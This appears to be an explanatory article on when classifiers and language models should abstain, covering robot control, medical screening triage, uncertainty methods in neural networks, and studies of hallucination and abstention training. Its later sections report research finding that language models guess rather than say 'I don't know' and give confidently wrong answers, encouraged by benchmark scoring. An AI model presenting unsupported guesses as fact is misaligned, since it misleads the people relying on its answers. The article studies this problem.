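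| Height of weight | Right label at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 2.5 | 74% |
| 2.75 | 0% |
| 2.875 | 31% |

Even this ideal classifier would have to request a test movement in about 38% of runs. More training examples can bring the real classifier closer to that rate but not below it. A more accurate height sensor could lower the rate, and so could treating the two tallest weights as one if the same controller setting is safe for both. Baumann and Schön suggest grouping changes this way when they barely affect the robot's motion, since learning a new controller for each would be inefficient.

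### What the safety theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that an experiment is safe. It multiplies the threshold by the chances that three components work: the SafeOpt search, the classifier's interval and the identification. With a threshold of 0.8 and a failure probability of 0.05 for each component, the bound is

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.69.

This would allow about 314 failures in 1,000 runs, almost six times as many as when the program ignored the weight. The simulation had none, so the 3/m bound puts the true failure rate below about 0.3%.

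The bound is so low mainly because it treats every wrong label as a failure. In the simulation, the pole usually stayed up even when the program ignored the weight. The bound also assumes the probability of the chosen label exactly equals the threshold, although it is often much higher. When the robot identifies the weight by moving, the calculation no longer includes the threshold, and the bound rises to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

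A user who wants a useful guarantee needs stricter settings. A threshold of 0.99 and three failure probabilities of 0.01 each would give a guarantee of 0.96, but the classifier would need much more data before it could answer. For now, the simulation results are better evidence of safety than the theorem, although they apply only to that simulation.

### How abstentions reduce later abstentions

Each label from a test movement narrows the interval for that photograph and for similar ones, so the classifier can classify more of them later. Baumann and Schön expect the relative savings to grow as the system runs longer.

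With a 95% Wilson interval and a threshold of 0.8, the robot would need as many examples of one kind of photograph as the clinic needed similar patients. If that kind of photograph always shows the same weight, the robot needs 16 test movements, which take 200 seconds. It then saves 12.5 seconds on each later photograph of that kind. The first 16 movements add no time compared with identifying the weight every time, because the robot would have made them anyway. If the photograph shows the same weight only 85% of the time, the robot needs about 246 movements, or 51 minutes. At 70%, the robot should go on making test movements indefinitely.

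The savings also depend on how often similar inputs return. A kind of photograph that appears 16 times in the robot's working life produces no savings. Chow's rule compares only the cost of a test movement with the cost of a wrong label, so it omits later savings and can undervalue an early identification. An identification near the end of the robot's life is worth no more than its immediate result.

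### Labels that come mostly from hard cases

Once the classifier starts to answer, it gets new labels only for inputs on which it abstains. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photographs are clear and 100 are blurred. The classifier needs 16 labels before it can answer the clear ones and always abstains on the blurred ones, so its training data contain 16 clear photographs and 100 blurred ones. If its best guess is right for 99% of clear photographs and 60% of blurred ones, its accuracy is 95% over all the photographs but would be only 65% on a sample with the same mix as the training data.

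This imbalance does not by itself bias the estimated probability for a particular photograph. The system uses only the photograph and the earlier data to decide whether to make a test movement, so among photographs that look the same, the labelled ones are a fair sample. The sample would be biased if, for example, a technician skipped the test movement whenever the weight felt light.

Baumann and Schön do not discuss this selection, but the proof of their interval appears to allow for it. The term for random labels relies on a bound from research on sequential decisions, where a program chooses each input based on earlier results. The bound requires only that each label be right on average, given its input and everything that came before. It also holds for all sample sizes at once, so the system can recheck the interval after every new example without a correction, although the errors in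 the constants remain.

The faster classifier of Murali and colleagues lacks this protection, because the proof of its interval assumes the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The thresholds and conformal methods that rely on held-out cases have a similar problem, because those cases must resemble the new ones, and cases labeled only after abstentions do not.

A more practical danger is that the system gets no labels for the inputs it answers. If an interval is too narrow and the classifier accepts the wrong weight, it will probably do so again for similar photographs, without a test movement to correct it. As with thresholds that adjust over time, someone has to check a random sample of the answers, for example by using a test movement to identify the weight in 5% of these runs. For 1,000 answers, this takes 50 test movements, or about ten minutes. If all 50 answers are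 correct, the error rate among the answers is below about 6% by the 3/m bound.

### How many times a program must answer "I don't know"

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied how many times a program must abstain before it can answer reliably. Their model is for programs whose actions affect what data they see. For each input, the program either gives an answer within ε of the truth or says "I don't know" and then observes the outcome. A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. They judge a program by the largest number of "I don't know" answers it can ever give.

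The simplest noisy example is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The program outputs "I don't know" and observes a toss each time, until Hoeffding's margin has shrunk to ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes 185 tosses, after which the program can answer every later question about the coin. For eight unrelated coins, like the eight combinations of answers to a clinic's three yes-or-no questions, it has to divide δ among them and needs 289 tosses of each, or 2,312 in total. For 1,024 coins, the total is about 545,000.

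Structure in the problem can greatly reduce the number of abstentions. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers, one of whom starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict whether there will be a fight tonight. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized outcomes might have to see all of them. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. If the owner predicts only when all remaining pairs agree, the outcome she sees after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one pair, so she abstains at most 89 times.

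The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an opponent chooses to cause as much trouble as possible. It therefore holds when the program's own behaviour determines the inputs, as it does for the robot. Li and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a traveller who guesses the costs of several routes from the first one she takes. Her guesses make that route look cheapest, so she keeps taking it and never learns that another is cheaper.

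#### Allowing a few mistakes

Ruling out every mistake can require a very large number of abstentions. Suppose exactly one of a million items is defective, and a program receives them in an unhelpful order. If it may never be wrong, it has to abstain up to 999,999 times, but if it is allowed one mistake, it can label every item "sound" until it reaches the defective one. Li and colleagues note the same problem with rules of the form "positive if all of these conditions hold", where the number of abstentions can grow exponentially with the number of possible conditions.

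Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, calculated how much a few permitted mistakes can help. When one mistake is permitted, their program keeps a list of all rules that fit the data so far, starting with H of them, and checks how they label each new input. If fewer than √H rules give a different label from the majority, the program outputs the majority's label. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know".

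Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least √H rules, so there can be at most √H of them before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √H rules, and the program can narrow these down without making another. The total number of "I don't know" answers is at most 2√H, and a better choice of cut-off reduces this bound to about √(2H). The table gives the bounds for a million possible rules.

| Mistakes allowed | Most "I don't know" answers |
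|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | About 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | About 126 |
| 20 | 0 |

These are worst-case figures for labels without noise, and the method has to track every possible rule, which is often impractical. They still show that avoiding the last mistake requires by far the most abstentions. In this example, allowing one mistake saves almost a million abstentions, while allowing a third mistake saves fewer than 200. Allowing one mistake may be worth the saving if the result is a dropped pole, but may not be if it is a missed cancer.

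### Paying for a test only when it is needed

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers a hospital that can either pay for a test that reveals a patient's true condition or predict the condition from symptoms. The hospital wants to run as few tests as possible while keeping the share of wrong labels below a limit α at all times, with probability at least 1 − δ. The method assumes that patients are independent and that the probability of disease follows a logistic curve with unknown coefficients.

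If the hospital knew the disease model's coefficients and the mix of patients, the best policy would be to test everyone whose probability of disease is close enough to one half. The method estimates both and tests a somewhat wider band to allow for errors in its estimates. It estimates the mix from the features of odd-numbered patients and fits the disease model to the test results of even-numbered patients, which keeps the two estimates independent.

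Baharav and colleagues prove that the number of tests their method runs beyond those of the fully informed policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of patients. If the method ran 100 extra tests on the first 1,000 patients, it would run about 316 on the first 10,000, so the extra tests per 100 patients would fall from 10 to about 3. But the fully informed policy also has to keep testing borderline patients, so the total number of tests grows in proportion to the number of patients. The robot's test with five weights has the same kind of minimum.

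In the simulations, with error limits of 5% and 10%, the method's error rate started far below the limit and rose toward it without exceeding it. The fully informed policy often exceeded the limit because it was designed to meet it only on average.

The error rate in this guarantee counts tested patients as correct, so it can be much lower than the selective risk, which is the error rate among untested patients. In the paper's main setting, the probability of disease lies between 0.27 and 0.73 because the analysis limits the features and coefficients. Every untested patient therefore has at least a 27% chance of a wrong label, and the hospital has to test at least 81% of patients to keep the overall error rate at 5%. Baharav and colleagues say the method can be extended to larger ranges, where some patients would be easier to classify. A hospital that uses such a guarantee should still ask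 for the selective risk.

### When an abstention returns no label

A classifier that abstains whenever it is uncertain may avoid errors without ever receiving the correct labels for the inputs it skipped. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) includes this case in a model where an opponent can insert any number of unusual inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. The classifier can abstain on inserted inputs without penalty, but it must limit both its wrong labels and its abstentions on ordinary inputs. The true labels contain no noise, even for inserted inputs.

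Avoiding wrong labels conflicts with avoiding needless abstentions, even for some very simple sets of rules. Yu and Blanchard prove that for any number a between 0 and 1, an opponent can force any program to make, on average, at least Tᵃ/32 wrong labels or at least T¹⁻ᵃ/2 needless abstentions over T inputs. With a million inputs and a = 0.5, this means at least 31 wrong labels or 500 needless abstentions. Choosing a = 0.25 lowers the first number to about 1 and raises the second to about 15,800.

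Another method's wrong labels grow at most as T³ᵃ, where T is the number of inputs, and its needless abstentions grow roughly as T¹⁻ᵃ, for a up to 1/3. With a = 0.25, both grow roughly as T to the power 3/4, so each makes up a shrinking share of all inputs. In the main model, the program receives the true label after every input. A modified method has nearly the same guarantees when the program receives the label only after making a prediction.

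This is the reverse of the robot's situation, where only an abstention produces a label. The result shows that a program can still learn when its abstentions return nothing, but only because it gets feedback on its answers. Without feedback on either, it cannot learn. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to doctors but never records their conclusions pays for the reviews and gets no data from them.

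### Sending withheld cases to people

When a medical classifier abstains, a doctor usually reviews the case. The work this takes can be measured by how many cases doctors read for each error they find. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026) reports on a classifier that labelled 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong. Its abstention rule withheld 18 labels, of which 12 were wrong. A doctor who reviewed these 18 scans without making a mistake would read 1.5 scans per error found, compared with about 6.6 reviews per error in the heartbeat study. But 22 errors would remain among the other 982 labels, so the classifier's error rate would fall only from 3.4% to 2.2%.

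The return can be much lower in harder conditions. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a classifier on images of the digestive tract whose resolution differed from that of the training images. The classifier was 68% accurate when it always answered. Sending the most uncertain 75% of images to experts raised its accuracy on the rest to 85%, but it still recognized only 61% of the abnormal images it kept. Patients with an abnormality in those images would have a 39% chance of a false all-clear.

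Both results come from existing images, and the calculations assume that the doctors are right. A Swedish randomized trial of breast-cancer screening measured the effect of software on radiologists' actual work. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives the trial's results for 80,033 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored the mammograms, and about 90% went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% went to two, each woman's mammogram was read 1.1 times on average instead of twice, which is 45% fewer readings.

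| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports a measured 44.3% reduction in reading work, with no increase in false positives. The detection rate was higher, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the ratio of detection rates runs from 1.0 to 1.5. These figures do not count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The software never gave a final label on its own, so the trial tested how to divide radiologists' time, not whether a program can safely classify cases without them.

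The Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* calculated what would have happened if software had classified the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as negative. Radiologists would have had about 712,000 fewer examinations to assess. Those examinations included 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening, or about one for every 6,700 examinations they were spared. They also included 625 of the 1,812 cancers that came to light between screening rounds. Radiologists had not caught these at screening, so the software would not have caused those misses, but it would have removed any chance of finding the cancers on a second look at the images.

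## Abstention in neural networks and language models

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights of the connections between them. Large networks classify photographs and answer questions far better than the small classifiers in earlier sections. But no known proof gives a useful uncertainty interval for a single output of a large network, so developers use substitutes, such as the disagreement among several networks or the confidence level that the network outputs.

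### Why the small-data proofs fail

The kernel intervals of Baumann and Schön use a measure of similarity that is fixed before the labels are known. A network learns its measure from the labels, so the label noise that the proof has to bound also affects the similarities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), describes one case where kernel mathematics applies. With infinitely wide layers, a network becomes a Gaussian process, which has a formula for uncertainty much like the power function. Real networks, however, have layers of finite width and adapt their similarities during training.

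Keeping every model that fits the data fails for a different reason. A large network can usually fit its training examples whatever their labels are, so it could also fit one more example with either label. The models that fit the data then disagree about every new input, and the program always abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener's version for noisy labels also fails, because it keeps every model until there are about 230 times as many examples as d, the measure of flexibility, which for a large network is usually at least the number of weights. ResNet-50, one of the image networks in the 2017 tests, has about 25 million weights, so this rule would need nearly 6 billion labelled images before it could discard any model, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million for training.

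### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian network starts with a prior over its weights w and computes a posterior, which favours weights that fit the training data. Its prediction is an average over all possible weights:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw.

Epistemic uncertainty is how much p(y | x, w) varies across the posterior over w. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the posterior concentrates as data grow, so with unlimited data this variation vanishes and only label noise remains. In simple models, the variation shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. It should stay large for inputs unlike any training example.

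Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, which doubles the number of quantities to learn. The Laplace approximation trains the network once and fits a bell curve around the final weights, using the curvature of the training loss. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws sample weights from a distribution closer to the true posterior, but takes far more computing time. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, studies that used a computationally intensive version of it as a reference confirmed that the faster approximations often differ substantially from it.

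#### Dropout

Dropout switches off random units during training, which makes the network less likely to rely on any one of them. Dropout sampling keeps switching off random units after training, runs the same input many times and measures how much the outputs vary. Geifman and El-Yaniv found it less useful than the network's ordinary output on ImageNet.

The variation in a model's output under dropout need not shrink as the training data grow. Suppose a model has a single weight, which dropout switches off half the time, and the right output for some input is 10. Training with squared error makes the model output 10 when the weight is on and 0 when it is off, even after a million examples. A real network's output depends on many units, which makes the variation smaller, but this reduction comes from the number of units, not the number of examples.

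#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. The spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty interval. Developers often measure the networks' disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is divided, and for two classes it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If one network gives flu a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the disagreement is zero.

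Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles of fully separate networks as the best of these methods, though also among those that require the most computation. But the spread of an ensemble does not measure sampling error directly. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best fit, so copies trained from different starting points all reach it, and their spread is zero whether they train on three examples or three million. Large networks have many good fits, and the spread shows how much these differ. The spread would include sampling error only if each network trained on a different resampled version of the data.

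A small ensemble also gives a poor interval. Even if five networks were perfect draws from the posterior and the truth were another, the truth would fall outside the range of their predictions a third of the time. It would take 39 networks for the range to contain the truth 95% of the time.

The spread between networks' estimates can also be small far from the data. Many networks use units that output either zero or a multiple of their input, and their class scores eventually grow in proportion to the distance from the data. Suppose three networks estimate a probability as 1/(1 + exp(−ax)), with a equal to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. At x = 1, their estimates run from 0.69 to 0.79. At x = 10, all three are above 0.999, even if no training example was near that point, so a rule that abstains when the networks disagree would not abstain there.

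Some methods instead measure an input's distance from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these, which need only one network, among the best at detecting unusual inputs. These methods don't produce a valid interval either, but they address the failure in this example.

### What sample size means for a single fact

A language model is a network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. A model may have learned from trillions of tokens, but its sample size for one person's birthday is the number of times that birthday appeared in its training text. Albert Einstein's appears often, but a stranger's might appear only once, in an obituary. A clinic has the same problem when almost all its patients have different combinations of symptoms, but it can pool similar cases. Pooling doesn't help with birthdays because other people's birthdays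 provide no information about the stranger's.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. They argue that a model trained only to predict text must produce such errors, even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors.

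The classifier accepts a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, where E is the set of possible errors. Half of its test cases are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random.

1. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share s of the errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least s of its output.
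2. Suppose it wrongly rejects a share r of the valid test statements. If the model is calibrated, in the sense that it puts the same total probability below the cut-off as the training distribution does, then a share r of its output also lies there. The valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, and the rest must be errors.
3. The classifier's error rate is (s + r)/2, because the two halves of the test count equally. Adding the first two steps gives

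model's error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − calibration gap.

The calibration gap is the difference between the two totals in the second step. It should be small after ordinary training, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities above the cut-off would improve the model's predictions.

### Facts seen once in training

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training data, no classifier can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Alan Turing found a way to use the training data alone to estimate how often such gaps come up. If we remove one example, its fact is missing from the rest if and only if that fact appears exactly once in the full data. The share of examples whose facts appear only once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new.

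If 20% of birthday facts appeared once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to give a wrong date at least about 20% of the time. In their argument, these errors concern birthdays that are missing from the data. The model may well give correct dates for the birthdays that appeared once, which the argument uses only to estimate how many are missing.

The theorem subtracts several terms from this share. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the error rate is, with probability at least 99%, no lower than

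s₁ − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap,

where s₁ is the share seen once. If s₁ is 0.2 and the calibration gap is zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. With 10,000 examples, it is below zero and has no force. Kalai and colleagues also give a method whose error rate is barely above s₁ when N is large, so no general bound could be much higher.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Each fact must be random and independent of the others, with only one way to state it. The test questions must come from the same distribution as the training questions, and the training text must be free of errors. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the last two assumptions fail. Dependence between facts lowers the error rate, because a model can often infer part of an answer. For example, a name and a profession make some nationalities more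 likely than others.

Of the theorem's conditions, calibration matters most for abstention. The training text in the theorem may include "I don't know", but a calibrated model outputs this only about as often as it appears in the text, regardless of which facts the model has been trained on. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar birthday would break the calibration condition, so the floor would not apply to it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The floor therefore applies to models after pretraining, the first stage, when they learn to predict text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes, later training can teach a model to abstain.

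### A score that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations on how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such a score, a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

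p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The test therefore rewards answering only when confidence exceeds t, as in Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

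Exams have long used such penalties. The new part of the proposal is to state t in the question, so that one model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues accept that the stated values may be arbitrary but argue that everyone can still agree on how to score the answers.

In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. With the scoring rule stated in the question,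 the safeguard improved the score for every model and penalty. (At a penalty of zero, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

The models abstained more as t rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

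### Whether models follow the stated rule

Stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt works only if the model applies it to a reasonable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points.

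Some decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule may answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9, but should never do the reverse. Without the extra line, no fixed set of beliefs could justify one model's decisions on up to 40% of questions.

Poor self-knowledge explains at most part of the failure. Moon also showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer under a stated threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. This is close to no response, although a gradual response would also score well below 1.

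This is a serious objection to relying on the prompt alone, but it does not refute the case for changing how benchmarks score answers. Developers could train models on the new score, which these small models had not been trained on. In Moon's own attempt, a 7-billion-weight model that learned from examples with stated thresholds did not follow new thresholds consistently. The larger models in the SimpleQA study did abstain more as t rose, so size or training probably helps.

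Other evidence suggests that a model can answer too readily even when its confidence is a useful guide to its errors. For Gemma 3 27B, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate across groups of questions. But when the model could decide for itself whether to abstain, it did so only when its confidence was below about 39%. Scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards this behaviour, though the result does not prove that such scoring caused it.

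### More confidence after further training

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different cause. After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer. One common method compares a preferred reply with a rejected one and increases the gap between their probabilities. The training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, however large it already is, and the method doesn't check whether the model has any basis for the preferred reply.

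They compared five models before and after this training, on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35. Part of this increase came from a rise in the total number of confident answers. The table gives the error rate among confident answers, calculated from the published counts.

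| Model | Confident answers before | Wrong among these | Confident answers after | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 3.9% | 25% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 2.6% | 31% | 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 2.6% | 25% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 8% | 3.2% | 24% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13% | 3.7% | 40% | 23.5% |

At a threshold of 0.95, selective risk was 3% to 4% before the training and 11% to 26% after it. Someone who set the threshold on a model before the training and kept it afterwards would get three to ten times as many errors per answer.

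The direction of the effect is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain. For Mistral-7B, one table in the paper gives 97 confident errors before training and another gives 63. One table shows accuracy falling from 52% to 42% after training, while another shows it rising on both sets of questions. Huang and colleagues also marked answers by matching them against lists of accepted names. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that this method can mark a correct answer wrong if the list lacks it. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of the errors by hand and report that more than 98.6% were real.

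Limiting the gap during training reduced confident errors by 35% compared with the standard method after eight passes through the preference data, but by only 2.4% after one pass. The limit may therefore matter most when developers train for an unusually long time.

### Detecting confident errors

A confidence threshold cannot remove errors whose confidence is above it, so Huang and colleagues looked for another signal that separates these errors from confident correct answers. They measured each signal by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A random signal has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1. If the correct answers score 0.99 and 0.97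 and the wrong ones 0.98 and 0.96, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

One popular signal is agreement between repeated answers. The program asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and abstains if the answers differ. A version called semantic entropy treats differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer. Its AUROC was 0.78 for models before the later training and 0.51 after it. Among confident answers, simple agreement had an AUROC of 0.54 in Mistral-7B and 0.52 in Qwen3-8B. Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its confident errors when the researchers asked again.

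An answer of three tokens with a mean probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, so the model will usually repeat it whether it is right or wrong. Because repeated answers all come from one set of weights, their spread shows how that model divides its probability between answers. An ensemble shows whether another model would divide it differently.

The best signal that needed no extra training was the entropy of the network's final output, with an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. The ordinary answer probability reached 0.66 and 0.72, so without extra training, looking inside the network added little. A separate classifier trained on the network's internal values reached about 0.80 to 0.82 for several versions of Mistral-7B, but it requires labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and its test questions were of the same kinds as its training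 questions.

Abstention then gave only a modest benefit. When the program withheld the 20% of confident answers with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. These accuracies imply that about 38% of the withheld answers were wrong for Mistral-7B and 48% for Qwen3-8B. If all of them had been wrong, accuracy would have reached about 93% and 92%. Ranking by answer probability instead of entropy produced the same gains.

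These results cover only answers that passed a threshold of 0.95, in two fairly small open models. Errors are much easier to detect when all answers are included, because many errors have low confidence.

### What training to abstain adds

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" instead of applying an external threshold. One method, TruthRL, gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which is the scoring rule above at t = 0.5. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared TruthRL with a threshold on the original model at the same coverage.

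At a fixed coverage c, the error rate can fall only if the model gives better answers or if the program withholds more of the wrong ones. Let r₀ be the error rate without abstention, A the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered, and D the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A new version withholds 30 answers, of which 24 would have been wrong, and corrects 4 others. That leaves 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17%. Without the corrections, it would have made 16 errors, or 23%.

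Zhang and colleagues applied this to three models and three sets of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined to answer, the original model got an average of 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5% for a threshold on the answer's probability. The trained model's remaining advantage came from better answers, with A averaging 5 percentage points, so much of the apparent benefit of learning to abstain was ordinary improvement in accuracy.

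The strong result for semantic entropy is compatible with its AUROC of 0.51 in the other study because Zhang and colleagues included the many uncertain answers that are easy to reject, and tested models that had not undergone TruthRL's training. A signal can remove most of the uncertain answers and still fail to detect the confident errors that remain.

The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and added a threshold afterwards, using a classifier on the network's internal values. At the same coverage, the average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods of training abstention. This approach did better than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, so the advantage was not consistent. The stronger argument for a separate threshold is that a hospital and a quiz app can use the same model with different thresholds.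 TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

### Stated confidence in place of an interval

A network's confidence can often replace an interval for ranking cases, but it lacks the interval's guarantee. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos and give its confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, while coverage fell from 98.7% to 63.7%. The reduction is useful, but the lower error rate is imprecise, since about 18 errors in 191 answers give a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 14%.

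Ortiz then tested whether the model's confidence falls when it has less evidence, by giving it 6 frames of each video instead of up to 18. Its median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and he concludes that the model does not recognize when it lacks evidence. But at the same threshold, the error rate stayed near 9% while coverage fell to 53.7%, so the model's confidence did fall on some of the questions where it should have. This may not hold for another model or another kind of missing evidence.

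Here too, held-out cases can guarantee only an average error rate, and only for similar questions. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted that probability using labelled questions, and applied the threshold outside the model. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5 when the labels came from the same questions. It did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75 on PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, when the labels came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

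A well-chosen threshold provides little evidence about one obscure birthday, because the held-out questions used to choose it concern other people. Asking the model again only draws another answer from the same weights. A search of public records is a better fallback because it provides new evidence about the person in question.
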